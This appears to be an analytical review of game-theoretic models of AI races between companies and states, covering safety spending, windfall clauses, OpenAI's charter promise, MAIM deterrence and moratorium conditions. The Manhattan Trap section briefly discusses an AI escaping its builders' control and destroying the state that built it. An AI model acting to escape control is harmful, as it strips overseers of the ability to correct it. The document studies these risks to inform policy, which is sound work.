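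The 2019 paper tests a version in which a disaster also wipes out the safe rival's payoff, and the thresholds for a short race stay the same. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because a safe developer racing an unsafe one would earn almost nothing anyway, and the payoffs do not include the developer's existing business or the lives of its staff. When Bova and colleagues let a disaster hit every company in the market, the middle zone grew.

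Harm to the public matters more for policy. Suppose that a disaster in the example above also harms bystanders by the equivalent of 100 per round for each developer. Unsafe development is then worse for society once the risk passes 14%, rather than 33%. The developers don't bear this harm, so their behavior doesn't change, and the middle zone now runs from 14% to 78%. Bova and colleagues likewise find that over-regulation is no longer an important concern once the harm to outsiders is large enough. They add that voluntary agreements between companies don't account for such harm and so cannot replace government targets.

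### Whether a few companies evolve

The thresholds assume a large population, but there are only a handful of frontier developers. Applying the same copying rule to five developers who race in pairs raises the upper threshold from 78% to 85%. With only two developers, unsafe behaviour has the advantage at any risk below 100%. If one is safe and the other unsafe, the safe one loses, sees its rival doing better and copies it. Neither can observe a pair of safe developers doing well. Two companies that thought ahead could see the benefit of joint safety without observing it.

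The simulated developers decide whom to copy by comparing average payoffs, which already include the risk of disaster. A real company sees individual outcomes, so a reckless rival that has been lucky so far looks like a success. A disaster bad enough to end the race would leave no developers to learn from it.

The strategies are also crude. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022), an overview of the group's work, acknowledges that these studies considered only the extremes of safe and unsafe development.

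Bova and colleagues concede in a footnote that large AI companies may be more forward-looking than small ones and less likely to learn by imitation. They still think the method is a useful first approximation, because companies are active in many applications of AI and are unsure what each is worth, so they have reason to experiment and to copy what works. That defence is plausible for the many firms that build products with AI, but for a few frontier developers who watch each other closely, it seems more realistic to assume that each tries to anticipate how the others will react.

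## What would lead rival laboratories to cooperate

Theorists have suggested several ways to help frontier developers cooperate, including better information about rivals, shared profits and cheaper computing. Cooperation here means only that every company keeps its safety work at an acceptable level. Askell and colleagues stress that such companies can still compete on everything else.

### Why markets may pay for too little safety

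Askell and colleagues argue that customers, courts and regulators put less pressure on AI companies to make their products safe than on companies in other industries.

Customers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. A hospital that buys an AI system can't tell how often it will fail by inspecting its neural network, so the hospital has little reason to pay more for a safer one. Waiting to see which systems cause accidents is a poor method if the first accident could be catastrophic. The developer may not know how safe its system is either, and an overconfident developer will spend too little on safety even without a rival.

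Courts can make a company pay only what it has. Suppose a company worth $100 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's expected loss is at most $1 billion. Other harms, such as a general loss of trust in online sources, are too diffuse to attribute to one company. Regulation could address both problems, but regulators would need detailed technical knowledge, and AI may change faster than they can write rules.

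Askell and colleagues assume here that companies care only about profit. They don't believe this, but use the assumption to study a bad case. They also warn that the assumption can become self-fulfilling if people treat companies that way.

### What makes cooperation likelier

Askell and colleagues derive five conditions for cooperation from a general version of the payoff tables in the first section. One is trust, the probability *p* that a company assigns to its rival being careful. The other four change the payoffs, and so how much trust a company needs. In the assurance game, A should be careful if *p* is above one half. Any one of the changes below lowers that threshold to one third.

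| Condition | Outcome it affects | A's payoff before | A's payoff after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger shared gains | Both are careful | 3 | 4 |
| Lower exposure | A is careful, B rushes | 1 | 1.5 |
| Less advantage from defecting | A rushes, B is careful | 2 | 1 |
| Larger shared losses | Both rush | 2 | 1.5 |

The last row helps because a company that expects a joint rush to end badly has more reason to avoid one. But larger shared losses can also backfire. If the payoff from a joint rush in the prisoner's dilemma falls from 2 to 0, A should be careful only if *p* is *below* one half. This is the game of chicken, in which a driver swerves only if the other seems unlikely to. Trust then does harm, an exception that Askell and colleagues note, because a company confident of its rival's caution has a reason to rush. Convincing companies that a joint rush would be catastrophic may therefore not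 be enough, because they also have to believe that rushing alone is not worth the risk.

A year earlier, *AI Governance* (Dafoe 2018), a research agenda from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had offered six similar conjectures about cooperation between states. Four of them closely match the conditions above: a strong shared interest in an agreement, existing trust, little danger from a defector and little reward for defecting. The other two are that the parties agree on what counts as compliance and can check it easily and quickly. Dafoe thought AI looked less promising than other fields on these last two, and also on the danger from defectors and the reward for defecting.

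The two additions also matter for companies. A developer might trust its rival's intentions but still not know whether the rival's testing is good enough.

Askell and colleagues propose four strategies:

- Correct false beliefs, for instance that rivals' interests conflict more than they do.
- Work together on research, especially on safety.
- Open more of AI development to outside scrutiny.
- Reward high standards, for instance with early access to the newest computing hardware.

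Companies can open up in small steps, each waiting for the other to respond, so that nobody risks much at once. Dafoe's agenda raises a difficulty with openness, since leaders should arguably stop their capabilities from spreading if close races are the most dangerous. A company could publish its safety procedures and keep its methods secret, but detailed evidence that a system is safe may also reveal what it can do. Joint work must also comply with antitrust law. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that this was still a concern when the three companies worked together on safety in 2026.

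Older industries offer some evidence on whether companies can police themselves. Askell and colleagues compare the American nuclear industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants, with Responsible Care, a programme run by chemical companies. Observers generally consider the nuclear scheme more successful. One possible reason is that a government regulator monitors it and can impose real penalties, which suggests self-regulation may work best when a government backs it.

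### Sharing the winnings

In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies would promise in advance to give away a large share of any extremely large profits. Their main aim was fairness. Bova and colleagues then used the 2013 race model to show that the clause could also make a race safer.

In that model, if there is no disaster, the winner gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. Suppose the winner gives away a share τ of its winnings. Let *w* measure how much a company minds the money going to good causes, from 0 (no worse than winning and keeping it) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). The winner now gets 1 − τ*w*, and a loser gets 1 − τ*w* − (1 − τ)*e*. The gap between winning and losing has shrunk from *e* to (1 − τ)*e*. Dividing both payoffs by 1 − τ*w* doesn't affect anyone's choices, and it turns the game back into the original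 one with a lower enmity:

effective enmity = *e*(1 − τ)/(1 − τ*w*)

Two bitter rivals with *e* = 1, μ = 1 and public information face a 67% risk of disaster. If *w* is 0.2, pledging half the winnings lowers effective enmity to 0.56 and the risk to 45%, while pledging 90% lowers effective enmity to 0.12 and the risk to 12%. Each company's expected payoff rises from 0.17 to 0.36 with the smaller pledge and to 0.68 with the larger one, because both gain more from the added safety than they give up in profit. If *w* were 1, the pledge would not lower effective enmity, so it works only if the companies see some value in the causes they support.

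Bova and colleagues find that companies have more reason to sign an agreement to give away their winnings when the race is more dangerous. With more competitors, a company may even gain by signing when it would rather see a rival win than win and have to give the winnings away.

The clause works less well when each company knows only its own capability. In the example above, a 90% pledge would then leave a 41% risk of disaster instead of 12%, because weak teams cut safety even when they hardly mind losing.

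The pledge also has to attract every important competitor, since a company that stays out still benefits from a safer race. Bova and colleagues suggest that the pledge should bind only if all competitors sign. That removes the temptation to stay out while others sign, but it lets a single company block the arrangement.

Timing matters because a company that expects to win has less to gain from a pledge. Suppose *e* is 0.5, *w* is 0.25 and the leader is 0.4 ahead, so it can already maintain a safety level of 0.8. Pledging a quarter of its winnings would let it reach full safety and raise its expected payoff from 0.8 to 0.94. Pledging everything would also bring full safety but lower the payoff to 0.75, so the leader would refuse. A leader at least 0.5 ahead is already fully safe and loses by making any pledge.

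Bova and colleagues recommend that companies sign the clause before anyone knows who is ahead. They also conclude that companies would rarely want to withdraw later, which seems too strong. In their standard example, with two companies, μ = 2 and enmity 0.5, the leader is at least 0.5 ahead 56% of the time, and would then be better off without the clause. Its withdrawal would not make the AI less safe in those cases. But companies that signed expecting to share the profits would know that the likely winner would want to withdraw.

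The larger problem is that the model assumes the winner will pay after the race, when it no longer has a rival to reassure and may be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. A company can also drop its profit limits before there is a windfall. OpenAI once limited investors' returns through a "capped-profit" structure, but has since become a public benefit corporation, a company that combines profit with a social purpose. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) argues that leading AI companies with very different legal structures all end up resolving conflicts in favour of financial interests.

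### When cheaper computing buys safety

A government or chip supplier could also influence a race through the price of computing power. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers who buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of the total performance. If it spends *x* on performance and *y* on safety, measured in units of computing, then its performance *p* and its odds of avoiding disaster *s* are

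*p* = *Bx*^β and *s* = *Ay*^α/*p*^θ

Here *A* and *B* measure how productive a laboratory's research is. α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing. The important number, θ, measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

When computing gets cheaper, developers buy more of it. If a developer doubles both *x* and *y*, its odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(α − θβ). Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and the developer starts with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster. If θ is 0.5, the chance rises to 83%. If θ is 1, it stays at 80%. If θ is 2, it falls to 74%, because the extra performance adds more danger than the extra safety work removes. Jensen and colleagues find that when identical developers choose their own spending, cheaper computing also makes the race safer if θ is below α/β and more dangerous if θ is above it.

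A tax on AI chips could therefore reduce the danger or increase it, and nobody has established which it would do for frontier AI. Jensen and colleagues cite one experiment in which language models trained to be helpful and models trained to be harmless improved similarly with size. That experiment is only weak evidence about systems far more capable than those of 2022.

Subsidising a single developer has less predictable effects. A very large subsidy makes the race almost perfectly safe, since rivals can barely compete and the favoured developer can devote ample resources to safety. A moderate subsidy can make the race more dangerous, because developers use much of the extra computing to improve performance. The result for very large subsidies assumes that developers want performance only to win. A company that valued capability for its own sake would keep improving performance even without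 a rival.

In the model, subsidizing the more careful developer is reliably the better choice only if that developer thinks safety is much harder to achieve than its rival does, and if only the winner can cause a disaster. When the developers differ in how bad they think a disaster would be, subsidizing the less careful one is often better. The less careful developer responds more strongly to competition, so a comfortable lead lets it spend more on safety, while its careful rival is less inclined to cut corners to catch up.

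Jensen and colleagues checked these results numerically for many combinations of values but did not prove them in general. The subsidies they model are unconditional, though they suggest that future models could study discounts for developers who commit to a level of safety, similar to the early access to hardware that Askell and colleagues proposed. Someone would still have to check how developers used the computing power, because the same chips serve both purposes.

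### OpenAI's promise to stop and assist

A company can also promise to leave the race. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". The charter gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

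OpenAI meant this promise as a commitment device, a way to bind itself to a future choice so that others can rely on it. In the 2013 model with public information, a leader that is 0.2 ahead of a bitter rival can raise its safety level only to 0.2 before the rival overtakes it. If the rival would rather help than overtake, the leader can take every precaution. The promise therefore matters most when OpenAI is behind, which is also when OpenAI would give up the most by keeping it.

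The charter leaves the details to "case-by-case agreements". It does not specify who would judge whether a rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious, who would estimate its chance of success, or how much staff or computing power OpenAI would hand over. It also does not cover what would happen if two projects qualified or if OpenAI were equally close. Breaking the promise would carry no penalty beyond damage to OpenAI's reputation, so a rival could not safely slow down because of it. The qualifying project might also belong to a company OpenAI especially wants to beat. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) described a rivalry so intense that the generative AI boom might have come later without it.

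The promise's status in 2026 is unclear. OpenAI's website still carried the charter in June, and Not For Private Gain, a campaign critical of OpenAI's restructuring, lists the promise as having survived along with the rest of the charter. But the promise is missing from the five principles that OpenAI's chief executive published in April in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). In the closest passage, Altman anticipates periods when OpenAI will need to collaborate with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further. OpenAI's June policy agenda presents the five principles as the ones that guide its work (OpenAI, 2026).

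Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. This slightly overstates what Altman wrote, since the new principles do not expressly withdraw the promise to do so, but a rival would be unwise to count on that promise. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI had already changed its mission statement six times in nine years of tax filings and had removed all references to safety from the 2025 form. OpenAI said that the new wording served the same goal.

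OpenAI's latest proposal, *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), praises commercial competition for driving progress and preventing a concentration of power, and proposes shared safety standards. Every developer would accept the same limits under these standards, whereas under its 2018 promise, only OpenAI would have to give way.

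## Models of states racing for advanced AI

The "teams" in the 2013 model could be companies or countries. Later researchers have modelled states specifically, which compete for military power and have no government above them to punish recklessness. Their results differ on whether a close race is more dangerous than an uneven one, and on whether rational governments could agree to stop.

### When a state that is behind gambles

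In Stafford and colleagues' model, each state can deploy a new military technology or wait until it knows more. Its knowledge has three levels. At level 2, it can choose between its newest version and a weaker one that it understands better. At level 3, it has mastered the technology and can deploy it safely. Winning is worth 0, a disaster −1 and losing −*e*, where *e* is enmity.

Suppose deploying the weaker version ends the race half the time, through victory or disaster, and otherwise changes nothing. A state at level 1 has only this version and barely understands it, so the risk of disaster is 20%. If the state is certain to lose by waiting, its expected payoff from waiting is −*e*. Its expected payoff from deploying is −0.2 − 0.5*e*, which is higher if *e* is above 0.4.

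If the laggard catches up at level 2, it can deploy the same version with a risk of, say, 5%. It also has more reason to wait, because it now expects to win half the time. Its payoff is −0.5*e* from waiting and −0.05 − 0.25*e* from deploying, so deploying is better if *e* is above 0.2.

| Enmity | A laggard | Tied rivals | Safer race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | waits | wait | no risk in either |
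| 0.2 to 0.4 | waits | deploy the version they understand | one with a clear leader |
| Above 0.4 | gambles | deploy the version they understand | a close one |

This simplified version assumes that tied rivals find their newest technology too risky to use. In the full model, the thresholds also depend on how quickly the laggard might catch up and on what the leader does, but the pattern is the same.

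Stafford and colleagues advise other countries to be cautious about helping the laggard catch up, or helping the leader pull so far ahead that the laggard gives up, because the right choice depends on enmity and on how capable the laggard is. They prefer reducing enmity. A related paper, *The IAEA Solution*, examines a bargain in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. If being ahead is very valuable, the bargain works only when the gap between the rivals is neither very large nor very small.

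Making a technology safer can make the race for it more dangerous. Stafford and colleagues calculate one case, with enmity at 0.3, in which both states always deploy their newest version if its risk of disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20%, the laggard can hold back, and above 20% neither state needs to use its newest version before mastering the technology. Cutting the risk from just above 20% to just below 17% would therefore make each deployment safer but the race more dangerous. Cutting it much further would make the race safer again.

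This finding complicates the advice that rivals should work together on safety. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers might sometimes wait to share a safety advance until it is large, or concentrate on making a less powerful version safer. But the states in the model know the risk exactly, and a government that can't tell a 17% risk from a 20% one won't respond so precisely. The finding is therefore only a weak reason to withhold safety research, though it is a reason to watch how states use it.

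### What rivals know about each other

A state can also race against a rival that is hardly competing. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. Emery-Xu and colleagues find in their model that knowing a rival's capability makes a race safer, unless a small lead nearly determines who wins. They compare this result with four historical cases.

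In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. He hoped the United States would believe it was far behind and give way. The Americans couldn't check the claim, and the US Air Force privately expected the Soviet Union to have hundreds of intercontinental missiles as early as 1959. The United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had only four, compared with its own 40. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that credible information might have prevented a dangerous race.

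The launch of the satellite Sputnik, also in October 1957, had a different effect. It was public proof of a small Soviet lead, and the United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. The other two cases are the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and South Africa. Under the treaty, states that know they are far behind mostly don't race. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race.

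These cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since the researchers chose them to fit its four combinations of secrecy and closeness. The fit is also loose. The United States had over 1,000 intercontinental missiles by 1965, so it kept building for years after learning that it was ahead. South Africa appears as a state close to a capable leader, although it had only six bombs, far fewer than either superpower.

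The history of the atomic bomb better supports the idea that races become more dangerous as the outcome becomes more predictable. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists still published important results. By 1942 the uncertainty had narrowed, and the United States could forecast when it would have a bomb. Its spending on the bomb rose to 0.4% of national income by 1944. The Trinity test went ahead in 1945 although some physicists still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere.

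Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore recommend openness early in a race and see more reason for secrecy near the end. To follow this advice, officials would have to know which stage they had reached, and the researchers admit that a race's decisiveness is hard to quantify. They suggest judging decisiveness by how confident governments sound about rapid progress. On that measure, exaggerated predictions about AI could make a race more dangerous, because states respond to what they believe.

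In the model, one state can also fear disaster less than another. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect autocracies to fear it less, because democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. In that case, a democracy chooses less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy. This expectation assumes that care for soldiers' lives carries over to AI safety, which is a guess.

### The Manhattan Trap

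Katzke and Futerman reason from two assumptions rather than a detailed model. They assume that superintelligence would be militarily decisive and that governments act rationally to survive. They conclude that, if so, a race would expose a state to war, loss of control over the AI, and a concentration of power at home.

Katzke and Futerman base their argument about war on nuclear deterrence. A decisive advantage would have to include the ability to stop an enemy from retaliating with nuclear weapons, so a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories before the project was complete. They see only three ways to race without a significant risk of such an attack. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it wouldn't be racing. The project might stay secret, which is unlikely given the buildings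 and electricity it would need. Or the rival might expect to win, in which case the race is close and neither side has time to spare for safety.

Their list leaves out a rival that understands the threat but doesn't dare to attack. Katzke and Futerman reply that a limited attack might seem less dangerous than permanent defeat. This is possible, but a government would have to choose an immediate risk of nuclear war over an uncertain future danger. Rendall and colleagues also report doubts about the assumption itself. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence, and others think that espionage would soon erase any lead. These doubts weaken the case for racing as much as the case against it, but they don't remove the danger of war, because states that wrongly fear a first strike may still be quick to fire in a crisis.

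The argument is that losing control would be disastrous, because an AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also destroy the state that built it. Losing control would also be more likely, because a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap in capability, since rivals would keep up with gradual progress. A sudden leap leaves little time to develop methods of control, and racing leaves even less.

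The point about severity seems sound for any system that can act on its own, but the point about likelihood is weaker. Katzke and Futerman show only that loss of control would be more likely in a sudden leap than in gradual progress. They decline to estimate how likely it would be, yet later summarise the result as a high probability. A risk could rise from 0.1% to 1%, and a frightened government might still accept it.

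Whoever controlled such a system could also use it to overpower their own country. A race meant to protect democracy from China might therefore end democracy in the United States, particularly if a few people built the system quickly and in secret. This is a serious objection to the usual moral case for an American victory. The danger fits less well with the assumption that states care most about survival, since a coup can leave a state as strong as before. An autocratic government might worry less about it than a democratic one.

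Katzke and Futerman infer that the race is an assurance game, and with their illustrative payoffs a state needs only a little trust in its rival to hold back. It needs much more in another of their examples, where the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% risk of losing control of it. If the United States refrains, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which would be just as bad. A government that cares only about survival would go ahead. It would hold back only if inspections brought the chance of a Chinese project below 10%, making it more than 90% sure of China's restraint. If racing carried a 50% risk of ruin, 50% confidence would be enough. Imperfect inspections can therefore support an agreement only if both governments think racing is very dangerous.

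Inspectors must also be able to check that states are complying with the agreement. Arms control often fails because inspections that reveal enough to prove compliance also reveal military secrets. Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence could be an exception, since it would require the largest data centres and would be distinct from civilian AI. They admit that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or needed much less computing power. Verification would also be harder if superintelligence grew out of ordinary commercial models. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike planes or missiles, is hard to count, and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong.

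### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang base a deterrence proposal on the threat of attack that Katzke and Futerman describe as a danger. The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If each state can sabotage the other's attempt to build superintelligence, neither gains by trying. Sabotage could be covert, or it could escalate to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, missile strikes on data centres. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, deterrence is one of three parts of the overall strategy, along with nonproliferation and competitiveness.

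The proposal combines a forecast that states will behave this way with advice to make the arrangement stable. The policy researcher Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, splits the forecast into three claims and gives his own probability for each, assuming that the United States leads:

- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence (70%).
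- If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60%).
- If so, the United States will back down instead of risking a world war (60%).

Multiplying these gives about 25%. The figures are one person's judgement, and six months is a modest result for a policy meant to prevent a race. Delaney adds that the arrangement might not last long enough for safe development, which could take years.

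Whether sabotage would work depends on how well a state protects its computers. AI developers currently rely on large, concentrated data centres that are fairly easy to damage. Attackers could also insert malicious code, or claim to have done so, to make a government distrust its own AI. But a determined state could move its computers underground or spread training across many places. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that better surveillance and defences may make covert sabotage impossible. Deterrence would then depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which the paper describes as dangerously unstable.

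Red lines are also hard to draw. A nuclear launch is a clear event, but a state could build up its computing power bit by bit without giving its rival an obvious moment to act, and even AI that improves itself might do so gradually. Delaney replies that deterrence doesn't always need a clear line. Russia doesn't know exactly which flight into NATO airspace would lead NATO to shoot, but the uncertainty still restrains it. China could also begin with small acts of sabotage to show that it was serious, but this would start the conflict that deterrence is supposed to avoid.

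MAIM also requires AI to improve at an intermediate pace. If AI improves very suddenly, the rival may notice too late. If it improves slowly, the leader may never gain a decisive advantage, and the rival has no reason to attack.

The most serious objection to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is that it relies on the threat of preventive attack against a state that has not attacked anyone, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on the threat of retaliation. Data centres also serve the wider economy and the armed forces, so a strike on them might look like the start of a larger war. And if a state began moving its computers underground, its rival would have a reason to strike before the work was finished.

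Governments that favour MAIM could reduce these dangers. Delaney suggests that they build data centres far from cities and military bases, and stop short of the strongest cyber defences, so that rivals can see what is happening and sabotage it without missiles. But weaker defences would also make the models easier to steal. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that no superpower would stay passive while its rival gained an insurmountable lead, so the threat of sabotage exists whether or not anyone adopts it as policy. That is a good reason to prepare for sabotage, but it doesn't establish that states could keep it limited.

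### When self-interest favours a moratorium

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) looks for conditions under which neither state would want to race, even without threats. In the model, each state chooses either to pause, which is completely safe, or to race, with a 15% risk of disaster if it wins. A state that wins safely gets 1, and its rival gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. An uncontrolled superintelligence lowers both states' payoffs by *C*, whoever built it.

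If a state has safety level *s* and its rival has *s*′, its expected payoff is

P(win) × [*s* − (1 − *s*)*C*] + P(lose) × [*s*′(1 − *W*) − (1 − *s*′)*C*]

Racing against a paused rival multiplies a state's odds of winning by *e*^((1 − *s*)/σ). Here *e* is again 2.718, and σ measures how uncertain the outcome is. Take two equally capable states with *W* = 1, so that the loser gets nothing, and σ = 0.1, as in the paper's main case. A state that races while its rival pauses then wins 82% of the time. The formulas give these payoffs:

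| | *C* = 1 | *C* = 5 | *C* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Race while the rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 | −1.08 |
| Pause while the rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 | −1.04 |

At *C* = 1 this is a prisoner's dilemma. At *C* = 5 it is an assurance game, and a state should pause if it thinks there is more than about a 20% chance that its rival will too. At *C* = 10 pausing is better whatever the rival does. A joint pause can hold once *C* passes about 1.6, meaning that disaster is 1.6 times as bad as victory is good, and it no longer depends on trust once *C* passes about 8.9.

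A lead changes the result. If one state would win 80% of the time under equal safety, there is no longer a range of *C* in which the outcome depends on trust, and both states pause once *C* is above 3.1. If one state would win 95% of the time, it pauses at any *C*, while its rival races until *C* reaches 3.9. Roussel and colleagues call this outcome "Subversion". The laggard also gambles in Stafford and colleagues' model, but here even a very weak laggard does so.

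These thresholds assume that both governments believe in a 15% risk, which Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. For the two equal states, changing only the believed risk gives:

| Believed risk from racing | A joint pause can hold if *C* is above | Pausing needs no trust if *C* is above |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.8 | 32 |
| 15% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.3 | 3.1 |

To join a pause, a government that expects a 5% risk must consider disaster about four times as bad as a government that expects 15% would have to. The table holds the speed gained by racing constant, but in the paper's own formulas a single number sets both risk and speed, so a riskier race is also faster. Under those formulas, at a 30% risk, a joint pause can hold if *C* is above 0.6, but pausing without trust requires *C* to exceed 21, because a paused state would almost certainly lose. The effect of believed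 risk on a state's willingness to pause alone therefore depends on an assumption about speed that the researchers don't defend separately.

The pause in this model is also unusually attractive because one of the two states still builds superintelligence, and does so without risk. If pausing left a 5% risk and racing gained the same speed as before, the threshold above which a joint pause holds would rise from about 1.6 to about 2.7. A real moratorium might mean that nobody builds superintelligence for decades, which each side would value differently.

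Roussel and colleagues think the perceived cost of disaster is rising, citing open letters, American opinion polls, the international declaration at Britain's 2023 summit and the founding of government AI safety institutes. This evidence shows that concern has spread, but not that either government would put *C* above 1.6. The researchers themselves think there is currently limited room for a moratorium.

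### What nobody has measured

To apply any of these models, an analyst would need to know how much worse each government considers a rival's victory than its own, and how it compares both with a shared disaster. Nobody has measured this for the United States or China. It is also unclear how much speed a state would gain by neglecting safety, how much a small lead would affect the outcome, and how either government would respond to an attack on its data centres.

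The models treat each state as one player, but a country may not have a single set of preferences. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that parties and officials pursue their own aims, and that a four-year presidential cycle rewards short-term decisions. In the United States, private companies also make many of the choices that the models assign to the government.

The two governments may also disagree about the danger. In the case of two equal states, suppose American leaders put *C* at 5 and Chinese leaders put it at 1. China then races whatever the United States does. The United States would have joined a pause, but it does better to race if China is racing. The result would be the same if the numbers were reversed. Delaney notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that today's language models will lead to superintelligence, but this is weak evidence of what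 Chinese leaders would do if they changed their minds.

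## Models in which rivals watch each other and can slow down

Teams in the 2013 model can't react to each other, but real developers see each other's releases every few months and could slow down when a rival does. In 2026 economists published several models in which a disaster would hurt every competitor. In some of these models, rivals can observe and respond to each other, which changes what transparency can achieve.

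### When stopping is permanent

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh model two firms that develop at the same speed until they stop. A firm that has stopped can't start again, but it keeps earning money from the technology it has. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may end both firms' profits forever. The danger comes from building more advanced technology rather than from using it, so it disappears once both firms have stopped.

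Consider a firm that is level with a rival that has just stopped. If another month of development would raise all its future profits by 3% and carries a 2% chance of disaster, it should continue. If the chance of disaster is 4%, it should stop. In general, it stops when

d log π/d*t* ≤ λ(*t*)

where π is its profit, *t* is its level of technology and λ is the hazard rate. The left side is the proportional gain in profit from going further while the rival stands still.

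If the firms see each other's decisions immediately and each knows the other is rational, neither goes past the point where two equally advanced firms would first meet this condition. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will notice and stop too. The more advanced firm also gets at least as far as it would if its rival had made no progress.

The upper limit can still be very dangerous. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, the hazard rate starts at 0.2 a year and grows by about half each year. If the firms always split the market equally, they stop after one year, and the formulas give a 22% chance of disaster by then. If a one-year lead instead gives a firm 2.7 times its rival's market share, the lower and upper limits are 1.9 and 3.5 years. In the equilibrium Fudenberg and Koh calculate, both firms continue to the upper limit, and the chance of disaster by then is 78%.

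News of a stop may also travel slowly. The firm that stops first then falls behind while its rival keeps developing, and the danger continues. If the news is slow enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster, as well as others in which both stop. With faster news, racing until disaster is no longer an equilibrium, but each firm would still rather stop second, so both may keep racing for a while.

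In another example, the hazard rate is constant at 1 a year, so disaster would strike after a year on average. Endless racing is an equilibrium only if news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive. Slow news matters little here because both firms gain so much by escaping the danger.

Distrust is a larger problem. Suppose each firm fears that its rival may be of a kind that never stops, and that news takes two years on average. The formulas give three ranges for the probability that a firm assigns to its rival being rational:

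- Below about 9%, every equilibrium is a race to disaster.
- Between 9% and 17%, rational firms may stop at once or race forever.
- Above 17%, two rational firms will probably stop. At 50%, the chance that they race forever is at most about 4%.

Avoiding a race to disaster requires more trust when the technology is less dangerous. If the hazard rate is 0.6 instead of 1, firms race to disaster in every equilibrium unless that probability is above about 38%.

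Faster news can do harm when trust is low. At a probability of about 8%, the firms can still stop together if news takes more than 2.3 years. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3 years, each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped, so neither stops. If it takes less than 0.6 years, a firm can risk stopping first. In this example the problem arises only when the probability is between about 7% and 12%, so the example is a weak argument against monitoring.

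These results depend on the danger ending when development stops. Fudenberg and Koh point out that if existing systems remain dangerous, a firm has to consider the hazard that further development would add. A severe but steady danger would give it no reason to stop. A firm that already expects to lose everything also has less reason to avoid extra risk.

### When firms can pause and resume

Existing systems remain dangerous in the September model. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets each firm choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing) and change it at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, which is slower than racing. If the more advanced firm gets ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. Firms are pacing when they advance together at speed *g*, so they never enter the dangerous zone.

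Each unit of a firm's own progress raises its profits at a proportional rate α, and each unit of its rival's progress lowers them at a rate β. Take a constant hazard rate λ beyond the safe point, a discount rate *r* of 0.05 a year, α − β = 0.04 and *g* = 0.5. If both firms pace from the edge of the safe zone, their profits grow by 2% a year. If both race, profits grow by 4% a year until disaster strikes. As multiples of current annual profit, the two plans are worth

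pacing: 1/(0.05 − 0.02) = 33.3

racing: 1/(0.05 − 0.04 + λ)

The value of racing falls from 50 at a hazard of 1% a year to 33.3 at 2% and 20 at 4%. Both firms therefore prefer joint pacing once the hazard exceeds 2%.

That comparison shows which joint plan the firms prefer, but a firm might still gain by departing from it. Fudenberg and Koh's main theorem gives two cutoffs for what can be an equilibrium, (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α. The lower cutoff is again 2%, while the upper one depends on α itself and is 3% if α is 0.06 and β is 0.02.

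| Hazard per year | Both pace | Both race |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | not an equilibrium | equilibrium |
| 2% to 3% | equilibrium | equilibrium |
| Above 3% | equilibrium | not an equilibrium |

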